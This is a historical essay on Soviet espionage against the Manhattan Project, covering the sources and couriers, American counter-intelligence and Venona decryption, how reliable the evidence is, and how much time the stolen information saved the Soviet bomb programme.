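Early in June 1945, between the Interim Committee's two debates on what to tell Stalin, the physicist Klaus Fuchs met Harry Gold, an American chemist working as a Soviet courier, in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the implosion bomb. Gold then went to Albuquerque and collected more material from David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Fuchs and Greenglass both worked at Los Alamos, but neither knew the other was spying.

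### Two rival services

Two Soviet organizations spied on the project, the foreign arm of the political police, known as state security, and the Red Army's GRU. Both set up stations in the United States after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1933, and at first they mostly sought information about industrial processes. They never divided the atomic work in an orderly way. Each recruited its own sources and told the other very little, so they sometimes pursued the same person.

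In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist working on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University in New York, told an old friend, Zalmond Franklin, that he was working on a powerful radioactive bomb. Franklin was a courier for Soviet state security, which then tried for years to recruit Hiskey and could not understand why such a committed communist kept refusing. Klehr and Haynes (2023) explain in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that Hiskey was already working for Arthur Adams, a GRU officer he had met in the autumn of 1941.

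Soviet state security was weak in the United States when the atomic work began. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that Moscow recalled most of its senior officers from the United States during Stalin's purges and shot them. By early 1941 only one experienced officer was left. His deputy was a border guard who had come to the country to run security for the Soviet exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair.

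The first atomic intelligence came from Britain. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) names John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister Lord Hankey, as the likely source of the report that reached Moscow in September 1941. In 1993, Cairncross denied his involvement. The diplomat Donald Maclean also passed on information at about the same time as the 1941 report.

Late in 1941 the New York station passed on gossip from a communist doctor that Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Columbia, was about to leave for London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. The station had no idea what this meant. A few months later Moscow told it to make the bomb a priority and sent the names of leading American scientists to approach, none of whom became a source.

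### From volunteer to courier

Most sources volunteered or came through communist friends and relatives. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, learned what Los Alamos was making only when he got there. On leave in New York in October 1944, he went looking for Soviet intelligence. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), he visited the Communist Party's office and eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote on military affairs for a Soviet paper. Hall gave him a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. In the summer of 1944, a stranger had left a package of secret project papers at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet officers wanted to recruit him but never identified him.

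Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of industrial spies, supplied two more sources. He urged Russell McNutt, a fellow communist, to get a job at Kellex, the company designing the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. He also learned that Greenglass, his wife Ethel's brother, was working on something secret in New Mexico. Army security had already identified Rosenberg as a communist and would have noticed him in Santa Fe, so he recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without making anyone suspicious.

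The station reported each candidate to Moscow, which decided whether to go ahead and did not want everyone. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein, gave the Soviet embassy in Washington a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and offered to help. But he did not work on the project and did not want to join it. He wanted a senior scientific post in the Soviet Union. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that state security thought the country already had plenty of theorists, and that it was looking for people who were turning the theory into a bomb.

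An approved source received a cover name and a courier. Couriers were often American communists, who attracted less attention than Soviet diplomats. Gold's training as a chemist helped him get on with scientists. Hall's first courier was his college roommate. The courier collected documents or handwritten notes and took them to a Soviet officer, who sent them on to Moscow by courier or reported the main points by cable. In late 1944 Adams drove off with a heavy suitcase in a car registered to Pavel Mikhailov, the acting Soviet consul in New York and head of the GRU's American station.

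In Moscow, Kurchatov assessed the papers and wrote requests for more. The Russian historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), compares the intelligence officers to conveyor belts between foreign sources and Soviet scientists. The officers understood little of the physics, and Kurchatov knew little or nothing about where the papers came from.

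### Klaus Fuchs and Harry Gold

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and took a doctorate in physics there. In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls gave him a job at Birmingham, where he helped calculate the critical mass of a bomb. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence late that year, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Haynes dates his recruitment to 1943, which is too late. Thomas Powers reported in The New York Review of Books in 1994 that Fuchs met the Soviet agent Ruth Werner five or six times before he left Britain. Werner worked for the GRU, and Fuchs gave it information on British atomic research.

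Fuchs sailed for America with a group of British scientists at the end of 1943, and the GRU transferred him to state security for reasons that are still unknown. The GRU had also arranged how he would recognize his new contact. Fuchs was to wait at an address in New York with a book in one hand and a tennis ball in the other, and the courier was to wear gloves and carry a third glove. State security's officers complained to one another that this was ridiculous, since the two men were supposed to avoid notice. The arrangement worked, and Fuchs met the courier, Gold, in February 1944.

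Fuchs and Gold met five times in New York. Fuchs was working on gaseous diffusion and gave detailed information about it to Gold, who took it to Anatoli Yatskov, a Soviet intelligence officer. They lost touch after Gold, who was also collecting from several industrial spies, missed some meetings and Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Fuchs had nobody to report to there, and Soviet state security did not know where he had gone.

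Gold found Fuchs again early in 1945, when Fuchs was visiting his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This time Fuchs gave him details of implosion. On 7 April Kurchatov wrote that Soviet scientists had learned about the implosion method "only recently". Powers took this to mean Fuchs's material. But Powers was writing a year before Hall's name became public, and Hall had described implosion to Kurnakov some months earlier.

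Fuchs gave Gold more information in Santa Fe in June and September 1945. In 1950 he told Michael Perrin, a British atomic official, that at the June meeting, six weeks before the Trinity test, he had handed over a written description of the plutonium bomb with a sketch and the main dimensions. In September he added the rates at which the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, from which Moscow could work out roughly how many bombs the Americans could make. The historian David Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's bulletin that Soviet files include a detailed description of the Trinity bomb based on information from Fuchs, which supports his account of the design. Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946, joined the atomic research station at Harwell and continued to spy.

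### Eight sources

| Source | Site | Service | Access | Material passed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Britain; New York; Los Alamos | GRU, then state security | Theoretical physicist | Gaseous diffusion; implosion bomb design | Confessed January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | State security | Junior physicist | Implosion and other design information | FBI suspect in early 1950s; public 1995 |
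| David Greenglass | Los Alamos, after a few weeks at Oak Ridge | State security | Army machinist on implosion | Sketch and 12 pages of notes; part of the triggering mechanism | Arrested June 1950 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge; Dayton, Ohio | GRU | Army radiation safety officer | Oak Ridge plants; polonium initiator | Public 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge; Los Alamos | State security, perhaps GRU earlier | Army technician | Unknown | FBI learned 1955; public 2019 |
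| Alan Nunn May | Canada, with visits to Chicago | GRU | Physicist on reactors | Reactor research; uranium sample | Identified September 1945 |
| Clarence Hiskey | Columbia; Chicago | GRU | Chemist | Uncertain; probably many documents | Removed 1944; named publicly 1948 |
| Russell McNutt | Kellex design office, New York | State security | Civil engineer | Information on the Oak Ridge diffusion plant | Public 2009 |

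Koval was born in Iowa to a communist family that moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. The GRU trained him and sent him back to the United States, where, by pure luck, the Army drafted him and assigned him to the project. He worked at Oak Ridge from August 1944 and at Dayton from June 1945, but never at Los Alamos. Some accounts get these sites wrong. Dayton produced the polonium for the initiator, a small device at the centre of the implosion bomb that releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. Koval sailed for Europe in 1948 and never returned. He became famous only in November 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

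The amount of material Hiskey supplied is hard to establish. Adams sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film in the first half of 1944, with samples of uranium and beryllium, and in August the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams. Klehr and Haynes think that much of this came from Hiskey, but they point out that Adams stayed at a Chicago hotel at least eight times before Hiskey moved to the city in October 1943. Adams may have had another source there. Hiskey denied everything until his death in 1998.

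McNutt could have given Soviet intelligence more if he had moved to Oak Ridge, as both Kellex and Soviet state security wanted. But he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York, so he stayed in the design office.

OSTI adds Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist at the Canadian project who defected in 1950 and always denied spying. It also lists several cover names without saying whose they were, but its sources end in 2002, and historians have since identified some of them. Fogel, an engineer, was McNutt, and Quantum, who supplied information on gaseous diffusion in 1943, was Podolsky.

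### What American counter-intelligence caught

Army security and the FBI began to detect Soviet contacts in early 1943. The FBI had bugged the house of Steve Nelson, the chief Communist Party organizer in the San Francisco area. Agents heard Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offer to help and hand over notes on his work. Weinberg lost his place on the project and took over Oppenheimer's teaching.

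In 1944 Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, had lunch with Grigory Kheifets, a Soviet state security officer working as a diplomat. The FBI and the Army were both having Kamen followed, and neither team of agents knew about the other until they ran into each other at the restaurant door. Kamen lost his job. He later testified that he and Kheifets had discussed only nuclear medicine, and Klehr and Haynes find no evidence that he took large amounts of information.

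Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army removed him from the project by calling him up and posting him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. An investigator searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of secret notes on the project. The FBI then searched Adams's hotel room in New York without a warrant and found notes that mentioned the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Agents followed Adams for more than a year, but he disappeared in January 1946 and later turned up in Moscow.

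Nobody arrested Hiskey or Adams for espionage. A trial would have drawn attention to the project and upset relations with an ally, and a court would have thrown out evidence from illegal searches. Removing a suspect at once also stopped him from passing on anything else, which mattered more to the officers than a conviction. But this approach left most of the network alone.

Roosevelt heard about the spying in general terms. In May 1943 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, wrote to Harry Hopkins that a Soviet official had paid Nelson to place communists in secret war industries. Stimson warned the president in September 1943 and again in December 1944. The cases known by then were mainly at Berkeley and Chicago. Neither man could have told Roosevelt about Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass, because no American officer suspected them before Roosevelt died. So although Roosevelt had good reason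 to think that Stalin knew about the project, he had no reason to think that Stalin had its bomb designs.

### Why the Los Alamos spies got through

By 1943, security officers on the atomic project were following Soviet officials and their contacts. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union ranked fourth among American counter-intelligence targets, after Germany, Japan and Italy, which may be true of the FBI's work as a whole but does not describe security on the atomic project well. The project's security officers found people by watching known communists and Soviet officers. They identified Weinberg and Hiskey this way, because both met people already under surveillance, but they found none of the Los Alamos spies by this method.

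Fuchs arrived with the British mission, and Groves accepted British assurances that its members were reliable. British security had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from a German consulate, and they gave little weight to a Nazi accusation against a refugee. Hall got in because his Harvard professors recommended him. The Army placed Greenglass, Seborer and Koval in the project as soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained men whom it posted wherever the project needed them.

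Oppenheimer's open scientific meetings helped a junior physicist like Hall, but they were not responsible for all the leaks. Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do his job, and Greenglass made moulds for the explosive lenses. Strict compartmentalization could have limited what Hall knew without stopping the other two.

The hardest problem was that the spies were volunteers who believed in the Soviet Union. Most did not spy for money, so there were no unexplained payments to trace. They also did not know about one another, so catching one did not automatically expose the rest. OSTI concludes that the United States could hardly have kept Soviet intelligence out of the project, given how many American communists and sympathizers there were and how large the Soviet network already was.

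This is probably right about the project as a whole, but less so about individuals. Army investigators had heard from Hiskey's former professors that he was an "out-and-out Red", and the project took him anyway. Greenglass and his wife had joined the Young Communist League in 1943. The project needed skilled people quickly, and if it had excluded everyone with a communist past, it would have lost some good scientists who never spied.

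### Gouzenko and the end of the wartime networks

On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with secret papers. They revealed a GRU network in Canada and identified Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Canadian reactor project who had visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944. In February 1945 May had told Soviet intelligence what he had learned, and he had also supplied a sample of uranium. Mackenzie King told Truman about the case at the end of September. It became public in February 1946, when the Canadian police made their first arrests. British police arrested May in March.

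Later in 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, who had carried messages between state security and scores of sources in the American government, went to the FBI. State security recalled the officers she could identify and shut down many of its networks. By the time new officers tried to revive them in 1947, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had left Los Alamos. In October 1948 Moscow complained to an officer in New York that the results of atomic espionage in the United States were unsatisfactory.

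### How Venona worked

The Venona programme uncovered the Los Alamos spies, though it took years. Carter Clarke, an Army intelligence officer, started it in 1943 because he feared that Stalin would make a separate peace with Germany. The Americans could easily collect Soviet cables but could not read them.

Soviet clerks encrypted cables in two steps. They used a code book to turn the words into groups of digits, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet of numbers that only the sender and receiver had. The cipher is unbreakable if each page is used only once, because the encrypted message could then stand for any text of the same length, depending on the key. But in 1942, under wartime pressure, the Soviet makers of the pads printed some pages twice, and different clerks used the copies.

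Reusing a key made the cipher breakable because subtracting one enciphered message from the other removes the key. Suppose a word has the code number 3715 and the key is 8462. Adding each pair of digits without carrying gives 1177. If another clerk uses the same key on the code number 6092, the result is 4454. Subtracting 4454 from 1177 digit by digit, without borrowing, gives 7723, the same result as subtracting 6092 from 3715. A codebreaker who can guess part of one message can then recover the matching part of the other. The Americans still had to reconstruct the code book, which they did by comparing many messages over several years.

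Meredith Gardner made the first real break on 20 December 1946, when he read part of a 1944 cable that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The programme's codebreakers eventually read nearly 3,000 messages, many of them only in part. Soviet stations sent most of the messages between 1942 and 1945, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives those years for most of the decryption.

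In 1949 a wartime cable gave the FBI a clear lead to Fuchs, since very few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia and then at Los Alamos. He confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950 and described his courier. The FBI had already interviewed Gold about industrial espionage. When agents searched Gold's home they found a map of Santa Fe, and he confessed to meeting Fuchs and also a soldier in Albuquerque. His confession led them to Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. Yatskov had broken a basic rule in June 1945 by sending one courier to two sources at the same laboratory. According to Gold, Yatskov did this because Greenglass's usual contact was unavailable.

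The American government would not reveal the Venona cables in court. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and prosecutors had no case without the cables, so he went free. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had never worked on the project, were executed in the electric chair in June 1953.

### Cables, notebooks and memoirs

The deciphered cables are the best evidence because Soviet officers wrote them at the time and did not expect Americans to read them. But they are full of gaps and cover names, and an officer reporting to Moscow had reason to make his sources sound good.

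Confessions and testimony can also be unreliable. Fuchs played down his later spying in Britain. Greenglass testified in 1951 that his sister Ethel had typed notes for Julius to pass on, although he had told a grand jury in 1950 that he had never spoken to her about the spying. He later said that his wife had probably done the typing but that he did not remember.

The Vassiliev notebooks fill many of the gaps. They became public in 2009 and contain more than a thousand pages of extracts and summaries from state security files. However, they are handwritten copies, and outside historians cannot compare them with the originals or tell what Vassiliev did not see.

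Seborer's case is a good test of Vassiliev's notebooks because the other evidence is independent of them. The notebooks include a 1947 message about a source called Godsend, who had been at Los Alamos and belonged to a group with his two brothers. The group's organizer had worked at Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes 2019) compares this account with FBI files from 1955. According to the files, Isidore Needleman, a former Amtorg lawyer, told a friend who was an FBI informant that Oscar Seborer had given the Soviets the "formula" for the atomic bomb. Needleman knew nothing about the notebooks, and Vassiliev made them long before the FBI released its files in 2011, so the match is hard to explain unless both are genuine.

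The identification is therefore strong, but it does not show how much Seborer gave away. Needleman made him sound like a major spy, while the 1947 message described the group as having "hardly been used". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have worked for the GRU earlier, which would explain the difference, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

Most GRU files are closed, so the list of known spies probably overrepresents those who worked for state security. The missing files can also mislead historians about what Moscow knew. Powers concluded from the documents available in 1994 that Moscow first learned the location of Los Alamos from Fuchs in early 1945. A GRU letter published since then shows that Adams had reported a plant in New Mexico by June 1944, although he also reported one in Mississippi.

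The memoirs of Soviet officers are the least reliable source. In 1992 Yatskov claimed that an important physicist code-named Perseus had spied at Los Alamos before Fuchs arrived, and journalists spent years looking for him. Klehr and Haynes argue that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly suspected. A later Russian book credited Hiskey's material to an American scientist named Martin Kemp, but Kemp was a GRU cover name, almost certainly Hiskey's.

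### Sudoplatov's charges

In April 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run assassinations and sabotage for Stalin, alleged in his memoir *Special Tasks* that Oppenheimer, Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. He wrote the book with his son and two American journalists. *Time* printed an extract, and many people believed the allegation.

The book claims that Oppenheimer told Kheifets in December 1941 that he and his colleagues were about to move to a new weapons laboratory, but nobody proposed one until almost a year later. It also claims that he brought Fuchs to Los Alamos. According to The New York Review of Books, Hans Bethe invited Peierls there, and Peierls asked to bring Fuchs. Szilard, another of the supposed spies at Los Alamos, never went there during the war.

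Soviet documents in the book's appendix also contradict its claim that Fermi and Oppenheimer helped Moscow. In March 1943 Kurchatov did not know that Fermi had started a reactor in Chicago three months earlier, which would be very strange if the two men were passing on information. State security also kept trying to recruit Oppenheimer until 1945, and Moscow repeatedly scolded its officers in the United States for failing. It gave up after Weinberg told them that Oppenheimer had become hostile. This is good evidence that Oppenheimer was not state security's agent, although it does not rule out contact with the GRU.

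The book made a more specific charge against Bohr. It claimed that when the first Soviet reactor would not start, the physicist Yakov Terletsky took the plans to Copenhagen in November 1945, and Bohr pointed out the fault. But the reactor did not exist yet. Yuri Smirnov, a veteran of the Soviet programme, writes in the Wilson Center's bulletin that work on its building began only in 1946, and that the reactor started without trouble that December.

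Terletsky did visit Bohr, and Beria's report to Stalin on the visit, which contains 22 questions and Bohr's answers, surfaced two months after the book appeared. Bohr said that he had not worked on the engineering and had never seen any of the plants. Almost everything else he said was already in the Smyth Report, an official American account of the project published that August. He said that each fission releases more than two neutrons, which was more precise than the Smyth Report's figure of between one and three, but physicists had published a value of 2.3 before the war.

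Terletsky and his interpreter reconstructed the conversation from memory, so the wording is not exact. But Bohr's son Aage was in the room and also said that his father had referred Terletsky to the Smyth Report. Bohr had refused to meet in secret, and the British embassy informed Groves of the approach by letter before the visit.

Bohr also repeated to Terletsky his case for international control, which Roosevelt and Churchill had refused to take up with Stalin in 1944. Beria sent it to Stalin with the rest of the interrogation.

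## What the stolen information gave the Soviet bomb project

Kurchatov, who helped write the questions for Bohr, had by then been reading stolen papers for three years. The first British material reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it for about a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway attributes the delay to the German advance on Moscow, when a bomb was still years away, and to Beria's suspicion of a trap, because the reports from his British agents seemed too good.

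On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research. That autumn Kurchatov first saw the intelligence, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

Soviet physicists had already come close to the report's main finding. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, the same figure the British had reached. Both calculations drew on a paper that Peierls had published openly. The German invasion kept the Soviet result out of print, and unlike the British, Soviet physicists had no experiments to support their figure.

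### Kurchatov's assessments of March 1943

Kurchatov became scientific head of the project in February 1943. On 7 March he sent a long assessment of the British papers to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the two officials who supervised the work. He wrote that the material was of enormous value and had provided "very important guidelines" for Soviet research (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995), and that it would let his scientists skip several laborious stages.

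Soviet physicists had expected to separate uranium isotopes in a centrifuge, but the British preferred gaseous diffusion, so Kurchatov added diffusion to his own plan. The British papers also indicated that ordinary uranium mixed with heavy water could sustain a chain reaction. Soviet physicists had come to doubt this and had too little heavy water to test it. Kurchatov considered whether the British had invented the papers to mislead him, but concluded that the papers described real work.

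A second memorandum, of 22 March, dealt with plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed scattered remarks in the British papers suggesting that a reactor might produce a bomb material to replace uranium-235. He went back to the *Physical Review*, where American physicists had published work on the elements beyond uranium in 1940, shortly before their committee began withholding such papers. He concluded from this work that element 94, which the Americans had secretly named plutonium, would probably fission like uranium-235. If so, a country could build a bomb without separating isotopes. He had no working cyclotron, the particle accelerator he needed to make a sample, so he asked for intelligence on what American laboratories had learned about the element.

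The idea of the plutonium route came partly from espionage and partly from an American journal in a Soviet library. Spies could then tell Kurchatov whether the route worked.

### Stolen results as a check

Kurchatov mostly kept the intelligence papers to himself. With Pervukhin's permission, he could show some of them to his deputies, and Khariton, who later ran the weapons laboratory, saw part of the material. Other scientists believed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems and passing on its results. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that much of that intuition came from the stolen papers.

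The secrecy protected the agents, since a careless remark by a physicist could have led Western investigators to them. It also forced Soviet scientists to derive or measure results again before using them, which took time but reduced the danger of relying on a false or badly copied document. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, argue that the intelligence would have been useless without these calculations, and that it saved Soviet physicists from some mistakes. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and were writing for an anniversary, but Khariton made much the same point in 1994. According to the Wilson Center, he wrote that the intelligence obtained in 1945 still needed an enormous amount of work before anyone could use it.

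Beria used foreign results to check up on the Soviet scientists. In 1946 the United States invited two Soviet observers to its atomic tests in the Pacific. One of them, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, was also at the Soviet test in 1949, and Beria drove over to ask him whether the explosion had looked like the American ones.

Stolen ideas could also mislead scientists. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American scheme for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government gave his report to a group under Zeldovich and withheld it from a second group, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The American scheme turned out to be unworkable, and neither country built it.

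### Two lathes and 20 kilograms of uranium

Kurchatov's laboratory started with two lathes, six tons of steel, one gram of radium and 20 kilograms of uranium, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. A progress report to Molotov, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1943), shows that work began slowly. An installation for separating uranium-235 was due by 1 January 1943, but in February only a draft design existed.

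In July 1943 Kurchatov told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. A government order in April 1944 called for 500 kilograms of uranium metal that year, half of one per cent of the 100 tons. The laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff. Its cyclotron began operating in September and made traces of plutonium, enough for chemists to begin studying the element but far too little for a bomb.

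On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent the past month studying some 3,000 pages of new material on foreign work. He called the Soviet position completely unsatisfactory, especially in raw materials and isotope separation, and asked for help. In December the government put Beria in charge of the uranium work in place of Molotov, eight months before it became a crash programme. The project was still growing modestly. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people, and Holloway estimates that the whole project had employed about 1,000 people or fewer earlier that year.

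Three years of intelligence had persuaded Stalin to pay for research but not for an industry. It took Hiroshima to do that.

### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria to direct all atomic work. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitza, were scientists. A new First Chief Directorate, under the armaments official Boris Vannikov, was to build and run the mines, reactors and plants.

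Kapitza soon fell out with Beria. In November he complained in a letter to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, and he suggested in a postscript that Stalin show Beria the letter. He also objected to repeating everything the Americans had done, because he thought the country could not afford it and should look for its own cheaper route. Stalin released him from the project in December. According to Kurchatov's handwritten notes (1946), Stalin told him on 25 January 1946 to work on "the Russian scale" and not to look for cheap solutions.

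The most urgent problem was uranium. The Manhattan Project had begun with rich Congolese ore already in New York, but in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which would not yield much. Kurchatov thought that the 100 tons of German uranium oxide found by Khariton's team had saved a year on the first reactor.

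Most of the uranium for the early programme came from eastern Europe. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the Czech border of the Soviet zone of Germany. A review of Holloway's history in the New York Review of Books reports that prisoners worked the Central Asian mines and that very few ever went free. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way. About half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it.

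A reactor also needed graphite purer than any Soviet factory had produced, because traces of boron absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Kurchatov could learn from intelligence that graphite had worked in America, but his staff still had to help a Moscow electrode factory learn to make graphite that pure. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, four years after Fermi's. It contained about 400 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium, less than the roughly 85 tons of uranium in the German oxide alone.

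That reactor was an experiment and produced very little plutonium. The first production reactor, in the Urals, started in June 1948. Its designers made the fuel channels vertical, whereas Hanford's were horizontal, so they were not simply copying an American plan. Faults then forced a shutdown. Holloway remembers the shutdown lasting a year, which is too long, because the reactor started only fourteen months before the bomb test.

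### What the Smyth Report added

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves wrote in the foreword that it contained all the scientific information he could release without harming national security, and he threatened to prosecute anyone who disclosed more. The report thus set the limits of what thousands of scientists could discuss. Kurchatov received it at once, and a Russian translation was ready for publication by 10 November.

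Smyth described the main ways of separating uranium isotopes and the production of plutonium in graphite reactors. He left out implosion, the design of the diffusion barrier and many exact measurements, some of which stayed secret until 1950.

Spies had already given Kurchatov much of what was in the Smyth Report, in greater detail. But the report was public, so he could show it to engineers and factory managers who were not allowed to see intelligence. It also confirmed, with the authority of the American government, that several very expensive methods had worked. That confirmation alone could greatly help a country decide where to spend scarce money.

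The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor by absorbing neutrons. The editors censored the sentence in the next edition, but Soviet translators compared the two and put it back. Feklisov, the Soviet officer who met Fuchs in London after the war, later claimed that the report contained deliberate disinformation. Zubok rejects the claim in the Wilson Center's bulletin.

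### Copying the plutonium bomb

From 1945, reports from Los Alamos gave Kurchatov information about plutonium's spontaneous fission that neither the Smyth Report nor his own laboratory could provide. Soviet physicists had no plutonium sample large enough to measure it, and Holloway says that Fuchs's information was completely new to them. The Americans had discovered that spontaneous fission ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb only when they tested their first reactor-made plutonium in 1944, and they had to reorganize Los Alamos around implosion. Kurchatov learned of both the problem and the solution four years before he had enough plutonium for a bomb.

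He and Khariton based their first bomb on Fuchs's description of the Trinity device. OSTI calls the two designs virtually identical. Holloway thinks the copy was probably not exact, since matching every part would not have been worthwhile. Khariton told Holloway they had copied the bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They could see a better way to build it, and in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter design of their own with nearly twice the yield.

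Fear also played a part in the choice of a design that had already exploded, since it was the safest option. Scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and then used the same list to hand out medals. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doubts that it existed.

The failure of uranium enrichment also pushed the Soviet project towards implosion. Holloway says that the first bomb would have been a uranium gun if the plants had produced highly enriched uranium early enough. They produced none until 1951, and the Soviet Union got a plutonium bomb first. Enrichment is the clearest example of the limits of espionage. Fuchs, McNutt and Podolsky had all given Moscow information on gaseous diffusion, but knowing how the process worked did not give Soviet factories a working barrier.

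The copied bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 at a site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, four years and nine days after Stalin's decree. Its yield was about 22 kilotons. The Americans had taken three years and nine months to get from Roosevelt's approval to the Trinity test. They had no design to copy, but they had far more industry and did not have to recover from an invasion.

### How much time the spying saved

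Most published estimates of the time saved fall between one and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave this range for Fuchs alone. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the interview, gives his reasoning that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This explains why Fuchs was a valuable source, but not how Dean estimated the time saved.

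OSTI says all Soviet espionage together saved the bomb project at least 12 to 18 months, citing Holloway's book and a history based on KGB files. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists put the saving at about two years "according to some estimates", which it did not identify in that passage. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports Holloway's view that espionage saved months or even years. Kovalchuk and colleagues say it saved about a year. These figures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

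Some Russians claimed little for espionage even though they had a reason to claim more. In May 1994, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service said that espionage had played "only a subsidiary role" in the Soviet bomb. It may have understated that role because it was distancing itself from Sudoplatov at the time.

Los Alamos gave up on the plutonium gun in July 1944 and tested implosion a year later. Without intelligence, Soviet scientists might have discovered that the gun would not work only when their own reactor produced plutonium, around the beginning of 1949. If implosion had then taken them a year as well, the bomb would have been delayed until about 1950. They might have been quicker, since Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission and could have foreseen the problem, or slower, since Los Alamos had more people and had been studying implosion since 1943.

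The stolen bomb design can hardly have saved much more than two years, because Soviet plants made highly enriched uranium in 1951, and a simple gun bomb was then possible without any knowledge of implosion. This limit is rough, since espionage may also have helped the enrichment plants. An estimate of one to two years is reasonable, but nobody can show whether it was ten months or eighteen.

### Why the Americans expected a later bomb

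The Soviet test came 1,505 days after Trinity. American forecasts made before it ranged from three years to twenty.

| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years for a capable country to catch up | Just over four years after Trinity |
| Groves | 1945 | Up to twenty years | Just over four years |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American lead | Just over four years |
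| Carpenter of DuPont | June 1945 | At least four or five years for a plutonium plant | Production reactor started after three |
| Another industrialist | June 1945 | Ten years for gaseous diffusion, or three with spies | First highly enriched uranium after about six |
| CIA | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |

Groves was wrong mainly about ore, and other officials shared part of his view. An undated top-secret assessment of what the Soviets might gain from French atomic research, held by History Commons, lists a shortage of uranium and the difficulty of building large plants as the main Soviet limitations. Beria did face both problems, but Groves did not foresee how many people Stalin would put to work on them, or that the Erzgebirge would prove rich in uranium.

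The scientists' predictions were much closer because they assumed that any country with good physicists could repeat the work. They were also lucky that two of their errors partly cancelled out. They had not allowed for the spies, and they had underestimated how hard it would be for a ruined country to find uranium and build reactors. If espionage saved one to two years, an unaided Soviet programme would have needed five or six, longer than either Bush and Conant or the Chicago scientists predicted.

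Kurchatov was more optimistic than any of them. He first promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain that they would miss the date. The test came about two years behind that schedule, though it seemed alarmingly early to Washington.

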